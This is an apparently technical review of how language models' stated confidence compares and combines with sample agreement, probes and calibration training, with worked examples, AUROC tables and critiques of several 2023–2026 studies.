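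### When samples agree but stated confidence is low

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in ten out of ten samples but states a confidence of 40%. Sampling consistency and semantic entropy both indicate full confidence in a wrong answer, so the stated confidence is the better guide. If the model also names Wellington as New Zealand's capital in all ten samples and again states 40%, sample agreement is the better guide because the answer is correct. Both cases have the same stated confidence and sample agreement, so a developer has to grade a set of such answers to find out which case is more common.

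In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) counted how often models repeated a wrong answer when asked again. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one whose answer was disputed. Without further training, each model answered and stated its confidence, then answered three more times. DeepSeek repeated its original mistake in all three extra answers for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

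Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. This reverses the usual order for prompted models. DeepSeek's AUROC also implies that its stated confidence was lower on the consistent errors than on most right answers. Its 90 right answers and nine wrong ones form 810 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.956 means that stated confidence misranked only about 36 of them. Even if all 36 involved the four consistent errors, each of those errors scored above only nine of the 90 right answers on average. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives an average of at most 23 of 91 right answers.

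The study is small, with 17 errors in total and only three extra samples per question. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand only the answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. They re-marked seven of these as correct, but would have missed any wrong answers the grader had accepted.

Models can also underrate right answers. When Meyer and colleagues showed DeepSeek its own answers and asked for the probability that each was right, it gave 77.6% on average, although 90.9% were right. Training can also cause underrating. After Cacioli retrained a Gemma model, it wrote "5%" next to about 110 right answers on a 1,000-question test. If a model like this gives the same answer every time, that agreement may be a better guide than its stated confidence.

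A low sampling temperature can also make samples agree. All the samples could then give the same answer and overstate the model's certainty, even if its stated confidence of 80% is accurate.

Filtering on agreement can't remove errors that the model repeats in every sample. DeepSeek's AUROC for agreement implies that at least 85 of its 90 right answers matched all three extra samples. Accepting only unanimous answers would therefore cut the error rate from 9.1% to about 4.4%, but three samples allow no stricter threshold. More samples would help only if the model sometimes gave a different answer to the questions it had got wrong.

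Repeated errors may be a much larger problem for small models. In Cacioli's study, Gemma 3 4B before retraining answered 729 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions wrong in all ten samples, though its wrong answers to a question may have differed. To catch a mistake a model repeats every time, a developer needs other evidence, such as a reference document or a model with different gaps in its knowledge. Training a probe to estimate confidence may not be enough, since Yax and colleagues' probe assigned too much confidence to consistent errors on unfamiliar topics.

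### When samples vary but stated confidence is high

Suppose the model now answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times, with a stated confidence of 95% each time. Only one city can be the capital, so at least half of these answers are wrong. More generally, if a question has one right answer and the grouping is accurate, the accuracy of the samples can't exceed the share in the largest group. If $\bar{q}$ is the average stated confidence, the model overstates its accuracy on the question by at least

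$$\bar{q} - \max_c \hat{p}_c.$$

In this example, the difference is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so a developer can detect the overconfidence without an answer key. But samples can vary even when high stated confidence is reasonable, as in these invented examples.

| Why the samples vary | Question | Ten answers | Agreement | Stated confidence | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is guessing | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra 5, Sydney 5 | 0.5 | 95% for both | Agreement |
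| Several answers are right | Name a river in Germany | Rhine 3, Elbe 3, Danube 2, Main 1, Weser 1 | 0.3 | 95% for all | Stated confidence |
| The grouping splits one answer | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | "Shakespeare" 5, "William Shakespeare" 5 | 0.5 | 95% for both | Stated confidence |
| The model can check its answer | What is 17 × 23? | 391 four times, six different wrong numbers | 0.4 for 391 | 95% for 391, 10% for the others | Stated confidence |

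In the arithmetic example, both numbers can be accurate. The model has a 40% chance of being right before it answers. Once it has written 391 and checked the multiplication, 95% confidence in that answer can be justified. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that reasoning models need separate training targets: the chance of solving the problem for confidence stated before reasoning, and the correctness of the answer for confidence stated afterwards.

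A model that nearly always states high confidence will do so on almost every question where its samples vary. Cacioli's Gemma model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its test answers before retraining. On 15.4% of the training questions, its ten samples included both right and wrong answers. If the test and training questions are alike, at least 13% of questions had both varied samples and near-maximum stated confidence. The real share is probably higher, because samples can also vary when all of them are wrong.

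Some of the disagreement in Meyer and colleagues' data may come from differences in wording. They compared answers by their text, and their rule failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell" during grading. They corrected the grades by hand but don't describe a similar check of the agreement score. The Brier score for Sonnet's agreement implies that at least ten of its 91 right answers failed to match one or more of the extra samples. If some of these differed only in wording, agreement was a better signal than its AUROC suggests.

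### Confidence as commitment to an answer

A model may state high confidence in answers that vary across samples because stated confidence measures how ready it is to commit to the answer it has just given. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this explanation in two phases. First, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, either on a ten-step scale of phrases or as a number from 0 to 100. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The prompts in the first phase didn't mention the later choice.

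Kumaran tested eight existing models without training them to state confidence. Four answered directly, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four reasoned first, including Kimi K2 Think. For each confidence signal, Kumaran computed one AUROC for how well it predicted the model's later choice and another for how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The gap is the first AUROC minus the second. Each setting in the table is one model on one benchmark.

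| Models | Confidence signal | Settings | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Stated, phrases | 8 | +0.13 |
| Direct answers | Stated, 0 to 100 | 7 | +0.20 |
| Direct answers | Calibrated token probability | 8 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning | Stated, phrases | 16 | +0.16 |
| Reasoning | Calibrated token probability | 7 | −0.03 |

Stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, while token probability predicted both about equally well. In the models that answered directly, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In the reasoning models, neither was consistently better.

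A positive gap would be expected if a model simply withheld every answer below a certain stated confidence, because that confidence would predict its choices perfectly even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models that answered directly, what remained of the phrase ratings still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness only at about chance (median AUROC 0.49).

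Activations in Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Kumaran trained probes on activations from just after the answer, before the model received the second-phase prompt. The probes predicted the later choice with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

These results fit Kumaran's account, but the model could also simply be misjudging its answer in the same way in both phases. That would produce the same gap without any separate readiness to commit, just as people who sincerely believe something false state high confidence in it and act on it. Removing the overlap with token probability doesn't rule this out, because the effect of a repeated misjudgement would remain. On either account, high stated confidence shows that the model will probably keep its answer, but is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

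The study compared stated confidence with token probability, not with agreement among samples, so it suggests why a model might be equally confident in "Canberra" and "Sydney" but doesn't test this. An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), also found that stated confidence helped predict when models would decline to answer, beyond what token probability predicted.

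### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether models take their own answer into account when stating confidence. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, before training them to state confidence. For each question, they filled in different answers and compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence level. On TriviaQA, they used up to 30 sampled answers per question. For many pairs of answers, the probabilities hardly changed. A model like this would, for example, state 95% confidence whether it had named Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital.

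The test somewhat overstates the problem, because two wrong answers should both get low confidence. In a multiple-choice question with four options, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so even a perfect judge would state almost the same confidence for both answers in half the pairs. Replacing the answer with meaningless padding gives stronger evidence. Before training, the models still stated high confidence, although there was no answer to assess.

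ADVICE trains a model on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, to raise its confidence in the right answer and lower it in the wrong one. After training, the models' stated confidence fell sharply when padding replaced the answer. Seo and colleagues conclude that a primary cause of overconfidence is that models ignore the answer when stating their confidence.

Their comparison with ConfTuner complicates this conclusion. ConfTuner trains confidence on graded answers but doesn't compare different answers to the same question. The table gives AUROC for the two models that Seo and colleagues trained with both methods on their TriviaQA data.

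| Model and benchmark | Before training | ADVICE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.516 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.708 |
| Mistral 7B, LogiQA | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.527 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.501 | 0.659 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 0.509 | 0.578 | 0.714 |

ConfTuner ranked answers better in all six cases, although the confidence formats differed slightly. ADVICE ranked them better on Llama, but for that comparison Seo and colleagues used a model that ConfTuner's developers had already trained on other data. They also report that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA (four measures and three models), but their published averages show 16. ConfTuner may also make confidence depend on the answer, but Seo and colleagues tested for this only in untrained models and models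 they had trained with ADVICE.

ADVICE's training data also leave out most consistent errors. Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, then sampled until they had a wrong answer to pair with the right one. The low-confidence examples are therefore mostly occasional errors on questions the model can answer. Training on them could teach the model to doubt its unusual answers, which also get low sample agreement, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

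Wang and Stengel-Eskin, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose a different cause, suggestibility. When a model is unsure, it may treat a claim in the prompt as evidence. For example, asking how confident it is that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 may raise its confidence simply by mentioning that date. If this is the cause, swapping the answer should have little effect on stated confidence mainly when the model is unsure, whereas if stated confidence generally doesn't depend on the answer, the swap should have little effect on familiar questions too.

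*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that the answer plays a larger role. A linear probe explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence from activations just after the answer, but only about 20% from activations just before it. The paper concludes that, after writing an answer, the model judges how well it fits the question. The two findings can be compatible, because a model could form its confidence after the answer and still base it mostly on the question.

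### Separate internal directions for accuracy and confidence

A model might also contain good information about its accuracy but fail to use it when stating confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this in the activations of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to state confidence. They trained one linear probe to predict the share of 50 sampled answers that were right, and another to predict stated confidence. On test questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

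Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

The low cosine doesn't show that the two quantities are unrelated. If the probes have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the correlation between their outputs is

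$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma w_2)}}.$$

If one probe reads only the first activation and the other reads only the second, the cosine between their directions is 0. But their outputs will still have a correlation of 0.8 if the two activations do. The probes also used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence.

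A second test derived one direction by comparing the model's average activations at high and low confidence, and another by comparing them at high and low accuracy. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same output, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar take this to mean that solving the problem disrupts the confidence report. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning improved stated confidence, but they studied a reasoning model and measured its reports rather than its activations.

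Other experiments show that shifting a model's activations along a direction for stated confidence can control the number it writes. In the Llama-3.1-8B base model, this moved average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48% to as low as 18% or as high as 88%. The method also worked on instruction-tuned models, but Miao and Ungar did not test it on models trained to state confidence.

Stated confidence sometimes keeps the information that a probe can find. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied EF-8B, a forecasting model that ends its output with a probability. A probe and the written probability ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model gave a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

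*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to state its confidence, which reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 52 percentage points to 4.5. Training mainly changed how the later layers turned activations into a confidence level. For errors where the model already had signs of low confidence, its stated confidence fell from high to low, which suggests that training improved its use of information it already had.

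## Whether combining the signals adds information

A second confidence signal is useful only if it helps predict whether an answer is right when the first signal is already known. Otherwise it is redundant. For signals $S_1$ and $S_2$ and correctness $Y$, the signal $S_2$ is redundant given $S_1$ when

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S_1, S_2) = P(Y = 1 \mid S_1)$$

for every pair of values that occurs. Redundancy can run in one direction only. If a model's stated confidence were a noisy copy of its sample agreement, it would be redundant given the agreement, but the agreement would not be redundant given the stated confidence.

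### A worked example

Suppose two signals are equally good. Each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is higher by $d$ for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC of either signal alone is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.76 when $d = 1$. If the signals have correlation $\rho$ among right answers and the same correlation among wrong answers, the AUROC of their average is

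$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right).$$

| Correlation among right and among wrong answers | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.76 |

The correlation has to be calculated separately for right and wrong answers. If half the answers are right, two signals with $\rho = 0$ within each group still have an overall correlation of 0.2, because both tend to be higher on right answers. Two signals can therefore have a positive overall correlation and still give the largest gain in the table.

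Averaging can also give a lower AUROC than the stronger signal alone when the other signal is much weaker. If the two AUROCs are 0.94 and 0.79 and $\rho = 0.5$, the weaker signal is redundant. The best weighting gives 0.94, the same as the stronger signal alone, and a plain average gives 0.91. With $\rho = 0$, the plain average would give 0.95 and the best weighting 0.96.

### Two samples from a reasoning model

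Del and colleagues ran the largest test of combining the signals in reasoning models. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, without training any of them to state confidence. Of the 17 tasks, three were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects (STEM), and six in what they call humanities, which includes law and business. For each question, they generated ten responses, each with a written confidence from 1 to 100, and repeatedly drew $K$ of the ten at random.

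Their stated-confidence score, $\mathrm{VC}$, is the average confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. The combined score adds the share of samples that gave that answer:

$$\mathrm{SCVC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{SC} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{VC}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

If two samples are both "Canberra", with confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.925$. If one is "Canberra" at 90% and the other is "Sydney", the method picks one at random. If it picks "Canberra", the score is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$.

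The table gives AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
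| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In mathematics, STEM and humanities, two samples scored on both stated confidence and agreement did better than eight samples scored on either signal alone. Going from a single stated confidence to two samples with both signals raised AUROC by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other two areas. In a fairer comparison, with two samples in both cases, adding agreement to stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in STEM and 0.045 in humanities. Accuracy was the same with one sample as with two, so better answers cannot explain the gain. Eight samples did improve accuracy in mathematics, where the most common answer was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for two.

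The large gain in mathematics depends heavily on one small task, 60 problems from the AIME competition, where AUROC rose from 0.664 for a single stated confidence to 0.895 for two samples with both signals. On the other two mathematics tasks, which have more than 1,300 questions each, the average gain was 0.079, not far above the gain in STEM. Without AIME, two samples with both signals also barely beat eight stated confidences in mathematics (0.816 against 0.812).

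The estimates are also least reliable on AIME. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, got about 96% of the problems right, so its AUROC depends on two or three errors. Del and colleagues' error ranges account for which of the ten responses they drew but not for which questions were in the test, so the ranges understate the uncertainty. The wording of the confidence prompt also hurt the baseline on AIME. In a separate comparison, a plainer request raised the AUROC of a single stated confidence in mathematics from 0.694 to 0.732.

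On 14 of the 17 tasks, combining both signals from two samples gave a higher AUROC than using either signal alone from eight. On the other three, AIME, law and the graduate-level science set GPQA Diamond, the combined AUROC was at most 0.014 lower.

Del and colleagues say that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This holds for the average in each area, but agreement was ahead on four individual tasks at eight samples.

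| Task, eight samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.941 |
| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.681 |
| Physics | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.838 |
| Engineering | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.873 |

In law, stated confidence was only slightly better than chance, and taking more samples hardly improved it. Combining the signals raised agreement there by only 0.013.

For prompted models that answer without long reasoning, agreement usually ranks answers better than stated confidence does. Long reasoning may change this order. When Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at its low and high reasoning settings with the same token budget, agreement was a markedly weaker signal at the high setting. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning already considers and discards several candidate answers, so another sample adds less information. The second sample still clearly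 added some, because the combined score beat stated confidence averaged over the same two samples.

### How much is tie-breaking

With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so most questions have the same score as many others. Stated confidence can break those ties, which explains part of the improvement from combining the two signals over using agreement alone.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 right and 20 wrong. Two samples are drawn for each question, and they agree on 76 of the questions the model gets right and 10 of those it gets wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 1,600 pairs. In half of these pairs agreement is tied, because the samples agree on both questions or disagree on both. Suppose also that stated confidence is higher for the right answer in 75% of the tied pairs and 75% of the rest. The combined rule ranks answers by agreement and uses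 stated confidence only to break ties.

| | Pairs | Agreement | Stated confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agreement | 800 | 400 (half of the ties) | 600 | 600 |
| Different agreement | 800 | 760 | 600 | 760 |
| AUROC | | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The combined rule outperforms agreement only on the tied pairs, and it outperforms stated confidence only on the other pairs, where agreement is right 95% of the time. Tie-breaking therefore explains why two-sample agreement looks weak alone and improves so much in combination, but it doesn't explain why the combination beats stated confidence. The combination can do that only if agreement contains information that stated confidence lacks. For example, when two samples give different answers to a question with one right answer, their accuracy can be at most 50%.

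Stated confidence adds information to an agreement score if it separates right from wrong answers among questions with equal agreement. Using it to break those ties can then raise AUROC. This gain is not an artefact of the metric, because breaking ties at random would leave the expected AUROC unchanged.

Tie-breaking also largely explains why the choice of weight has so little effect. Del and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and found almost the same AUROC everywhere except at the two ends, where one signal drops out. With two samples, the agreement scores of any two questions differ by either 0 or 0.5. If all stated confidences lie between 70% and 100%, every $\lambda$ above 0.375 and below 1 ranks all the unanimous questions above all the split ones and uses stated confidence only to order questions within each group. All these weights produce the same ranking, so the flat curve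 is little evidence of how much information each signal contributes.

The gain could also arise because both signals are noisy estimates of the same quantity. Suppose a model's stated confidence is a rough estimate of how often it would repeat its answer. Agreement between two samples is also a rough estimate of this frequency, so averaging the two signals would reduce the noise and raise AUROC, even if stated confidence added no information to the agreement among thousands of samples.

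On this account, the advantage over agreement alone should shrink as the number of samples grows, and it did. Between two and eight samples, it fell from 0.136 to 0.090 in mathematics, from 0.136 to 0.065 in STEM and from 0.116 to 0.057 in humanities. The remaining advantage at eight samples could reflect separate information or leftover noise, because eight samples often miss a model's rarer answers.

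The rank correlation between the two signals also rose with the number of samples in every area and was lowest in mathematics. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals capture different information early in sampling and later converge. Noise alone would produce the same rise, because an agreement score based on two samples is too crude to correlate strongly with anything. Del and colleagues also calculated the correlation over right and wrong answers together, but the gain from combining the signals depends on the correlation within each group.

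### The rule for combining matters

Chen and Mueller (2023) proposed an early hybrid of this kind, BSDetector, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*. It compares a model's answer with five further samples. It also asks the model two follow-up questions about whether the answer is correct, and scores each reply 1 for correct, 0 for incorrect and 0.5 for uncertain. They chose this format because the model nearly always rated itself above 90 when asked for a score from 0 to 100. The final score weights agreement with the samples at 0.7 and self-assessment at 0.3.

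They tested it on two older OpenAI models and did not train either model to state confidence. The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo. CSQA tests common sense, and SVAMP is a set of simple maths problems.

| Dataset | Agreement, no reasoning | Self-assessment | Hybrid, no reasoning in samples | Hybrid, reasoning in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
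| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The full hybrid performs much better than either signal alone, but not all of the improvement comes from combining them. Its five samples reason step by step, while the samples in the agreement baseline do not. Without that reasoning, the hybrid beat self-assessment on GSM8K by only 0.006. The gains on the other three datasets ranged from 0.043 to 0.103, but these may be partly due to the matching rule, since the baseline also lacked the hybrid's check for exact matches.

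Reasoning in the samples also changes what agreement measures. On GSM8K, the answers being judged were right only 47% of the time. Samples that reason are probably more accurate, so comparing an answer with them is like checking it against a better solver. Chen and Mueller do not report an AUROC for agreement with reasoning samples alone, so we cannot tell how much self-assessment adds to the full method.

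Some combining rules discard the information they are supposed to add. For example, Hobelsberger and colleagues scored multi-sample confidence as the majority answer's share of the total stated confidence. If all five sampled answers are "Canberra", this share is 1 whether the model stated 99% confidence each time or 60%. The rule therefore can't use stated confidence to distinguish between questions with unanimous answers, which is where stated confidence would be most useful as a supplement to an untrained model's agreement.

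Wang and Stengel-Eskin included confidence-weighted agreement as a baseline for models they did not train. On TriviaQA, weighting agreement by confidence lowered its AUROC for all four models in their main comparison, for example from 0.785 to 0.704 for Qwen3-8B. On the harder SimpleQA questions, weighting raised AUROC by about 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Combining agreement with another signal from a single output has also produced mixed results. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA, a hybrid score, on Llama 3.2 3B. It multiplies disagreement among ten samples by the negative log probability of the answer's text. They chose text probability because it was less overconfident than stated confidence. Compared with text probability alone, CoCoA raised AUROC from 0.836 to 0.844 on SQuAD, made no difference on TriviaQA and lowered it from 0.838 to 0.786 on GSM8K. Agreement therefore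 added little to a good single-output score in these tests, at least when the two were multiplied.

Meyer and colleagues took the plain average of written confidence and agreement with three extra samples. This raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5. The 95% intervals for the change both include zero (−0.029 to 0.086 for DeepSeek and −0.089 to 0.063 for Sonnet), so the study found no reliable benefit. With 99 questions and eight or nine errors per model, it could not have ruled out a gain as large as the one Del's group found in STEM.

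The conditions also differ in ways that make a gain less likely. Written confidence already ranked these short trivia answers very well, so there was little room for improvement, and agreement was a much weaker signal. Equal weights suit two signals of similar quality, as the example with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.79 shows. Agreement also moves in steps of a third, so one sample that fails to match lowers the average by 0.17, more than most differences in stated confidence would. Some of Sonnet's mismatches occurred on right answers and may have been only differences in wording. Averaging also worsened Sonnet's Brier score from 0.049 to 0.069.

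### Correcting stated confidence before combining it

Wang and Stengel-Eskin improved the stated signal before adding agreement to it. Their method, DINCO, has the model produce distractors, which are plausible rival answers, and asks for its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f(c)$ the confidence in distractor $c$, the normalised score is

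$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c w_c\, f(c)\right)}.$$

The weight $w_c$, which comes from a natural language inference model, is small for distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. Suppose a model gives 90% to Sydney as Australia's capital, but also 90% to Canberra and 20% to Melbourne when asked about them separately. If each weight is 1, its normalised confidence in Sydney is 0.9/2, or 0.45. The three confidences are inconsistent because they add up to 2 when only one answer can be right, which can't be seen from the 90% for Sydney alone. This can happen even if all the model's samples say Sydney, so the method can in principle lower the score of an error that the model makes in every sample.

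The final score is the average of normalised confidence and sample agreement. In the main tests, the confidence $f$ is P(True) rather than a written number. None of the models was trained for this purpose. The table gives AUROC. Agreement and normalised confidence each use a budget of ten, while the combination uses five samples and five distractors.

| Model and benchmark | Confidence, not normalised | Agreement | Normalised confidence | Combination |
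|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

The combination ranked answers better than either component in all six cases, beating the better one by 0.014 to 0.036. It split a fixed number of calls between the components, so the gain did not come from extra samples, but the combination took 32% more computation than agreement alone. On SimpleQA, the probability of the answer's text, which needs only one output, did slightly better than the combination for both models, with AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.773.

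This study also provides the best evidence against the noise explanation. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples used to measure agreement to 100, which should remove most of the sampling noise. Agreement barely improved and stayed well behind the combination. About 17% of question pairs still had the same agreement score. If these ties all came from unanimous questions, the model gave the same answer in all 100 samples on about 41% of the questions. The confidence signal can apparently help separate right answers from wrong ones in such a group, which more samples cannot do.

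Another test on the same model and benchmark supports the same conclusion. Wang and Stengel-Eskin took ten candidate answers to each question and compared the one the model was most likely to generate with the one it rated most likely to be correct. The two matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions. A model can therefore favor one answer when generating and another when judging, although the mismatch doesn't show which is better. Grouping errors could also limit agreement in the 100-sample test, because if a classifier fails to match two wordings of an answer, drawing more samples won't correct the error.

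The gain did not carry over to confidence that the models wrote as a number. On SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin also ran a version of the method that uses text but no probabilities. The table gives AUROC followed by ECE.

| Model | Agreement | Normalised written confidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.750 / 0.220 | 0.607 / 0.213 | 0.605 / 0.161 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.748 / 0.170 | 0.595 / 0.208 | 0.697 / 0.079 |

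For both models, the combination was better calibrated than agreement alone but worse at ranking answers. A developer who wanted to know which answers to check would have done better with agreement alone. The combination may have ranked answers worse partly because it used five samples, while agreement used ten. Written confidence was also a weak signal here, and weighting the two signals equally gave it too much influence. A rule fitted to graded answers could have given it less weight.

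On long biographies, which a grader split into separate claims, combining the signals again improved calibration more than ranking. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.162 with agreement alone to 0.076 with both signals, while AUROC stayed about the same (0.771 and 0.767).

### After training to state confidence

All the gains so far from combining the signals come from models that were not trained to state their confidence. Such training could reduce the gain, because agreement between samples has less to add when the stated confidence is more accurate. If the model is trained to predict agreement, its stated confidence is redundant except where it smooths out sampling noise or the model also learns from graded answers. Training on correctness could instead make the two signals more complementary, if the model learns to state low confidence in errors that it repeats in every sample.

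Damani and colleagues come closest to testing this, with the model they trained by RLCR, whose reward covers both the answer and its written confidence. They sampled several answers to each question and chose the one with the highest total confidence:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, q_i.$$

Suppose three sampled answers are "Sydney", with a confidence of 30% each, and two are "Canberra", with 70% each. A majority vote picks Sydney. A vote weighted by confidence picks Canberra, because its total is 1.4 and Sydney's is 0.9.

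On average over seven datasets, weighting votes by the trained model's written confidence was more accurate than taking a plain majority vote, choosing the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability of the text. The written confidence therefore adds information beyond the vote counts when choosing among the model's answers to one question.

This test measures how often the chosen answer is right, whereas Del's group tested how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones across questions. The weights make no difference when all the samples agree, so the result provides no evidence about consistent errors. The comparison also used only the RLCR model, and a model without calibration training might have gained just as much from weighted voting.

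The same data would allow a direct test, because the winning total divided by the number of samples is already a combined confidence score. It equals the share of samples that gave the winning answer multiplied by their average confidence, which is $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$ for Canberra. Unlike the ratio that Hobelsberger's group used, it still varies with stated confidence when every sample agrees. Damani and colleagues' main results do not include an AUROC for this score or any other combination of confidence and agreement.

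Two of their other findings suggest that the gain could be smaller after training, at least on familiar questions. When the trained model assessed the same answer several times, its written confidence usually varied little, and averaging the assessments improved the Brier score only modestly. The trained model's written confidence therefore contains little random noise that a second signal could cancel.

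They also added up the model's confidence in the different answers it gave to each question. On HotpotQA, the training domain, these totals were close to 1, as they should be when only one answer can be right. If an untrained model gives 90% to both Canberra and Sydney, it takes agreement or distractors to reveal the conflict, whereas confidences of 50% each already reflect it. On other datasets, the totals often exceeded 1, so agreement probably adds more information there.

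Separate AUROCs can't show whether combining two signals adds information, because that also depends on how correlated the signals are. Steyvers and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1-mini on calibrated agreement, reported AUROCs on MMLU-Pro of 0.68 for the trained model's stated confidence and 0.71 for agreement among the original model's samples. If these two signals were normally distributed and measured on the same answers, the best combination would reach 0.77 if they were uncorrelated among right answers and among wrong answers, 0.72 if the correlation within each group were 0.5, and 0.71 if it were about 0.85.

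A direct test would take the samples and the stated confidence from the same trained model and grade one answer per question. On half of the questions, researchers would fit

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 R,$$

where $A$ is agreement and $R$ is stated confidence. On the other half, they would compare its AUROC and Brier score with those of models fitted to $A$ alone and $R$ alone. Running the test with both a few samples and many would show how much of any gain is only noise reduction. Researchers could also calculate the AUROC of stated confidence on just the unanimous questions, where agreement is constant and any value reliably above 0.5 means that the trained report helps to identify consistent errors.
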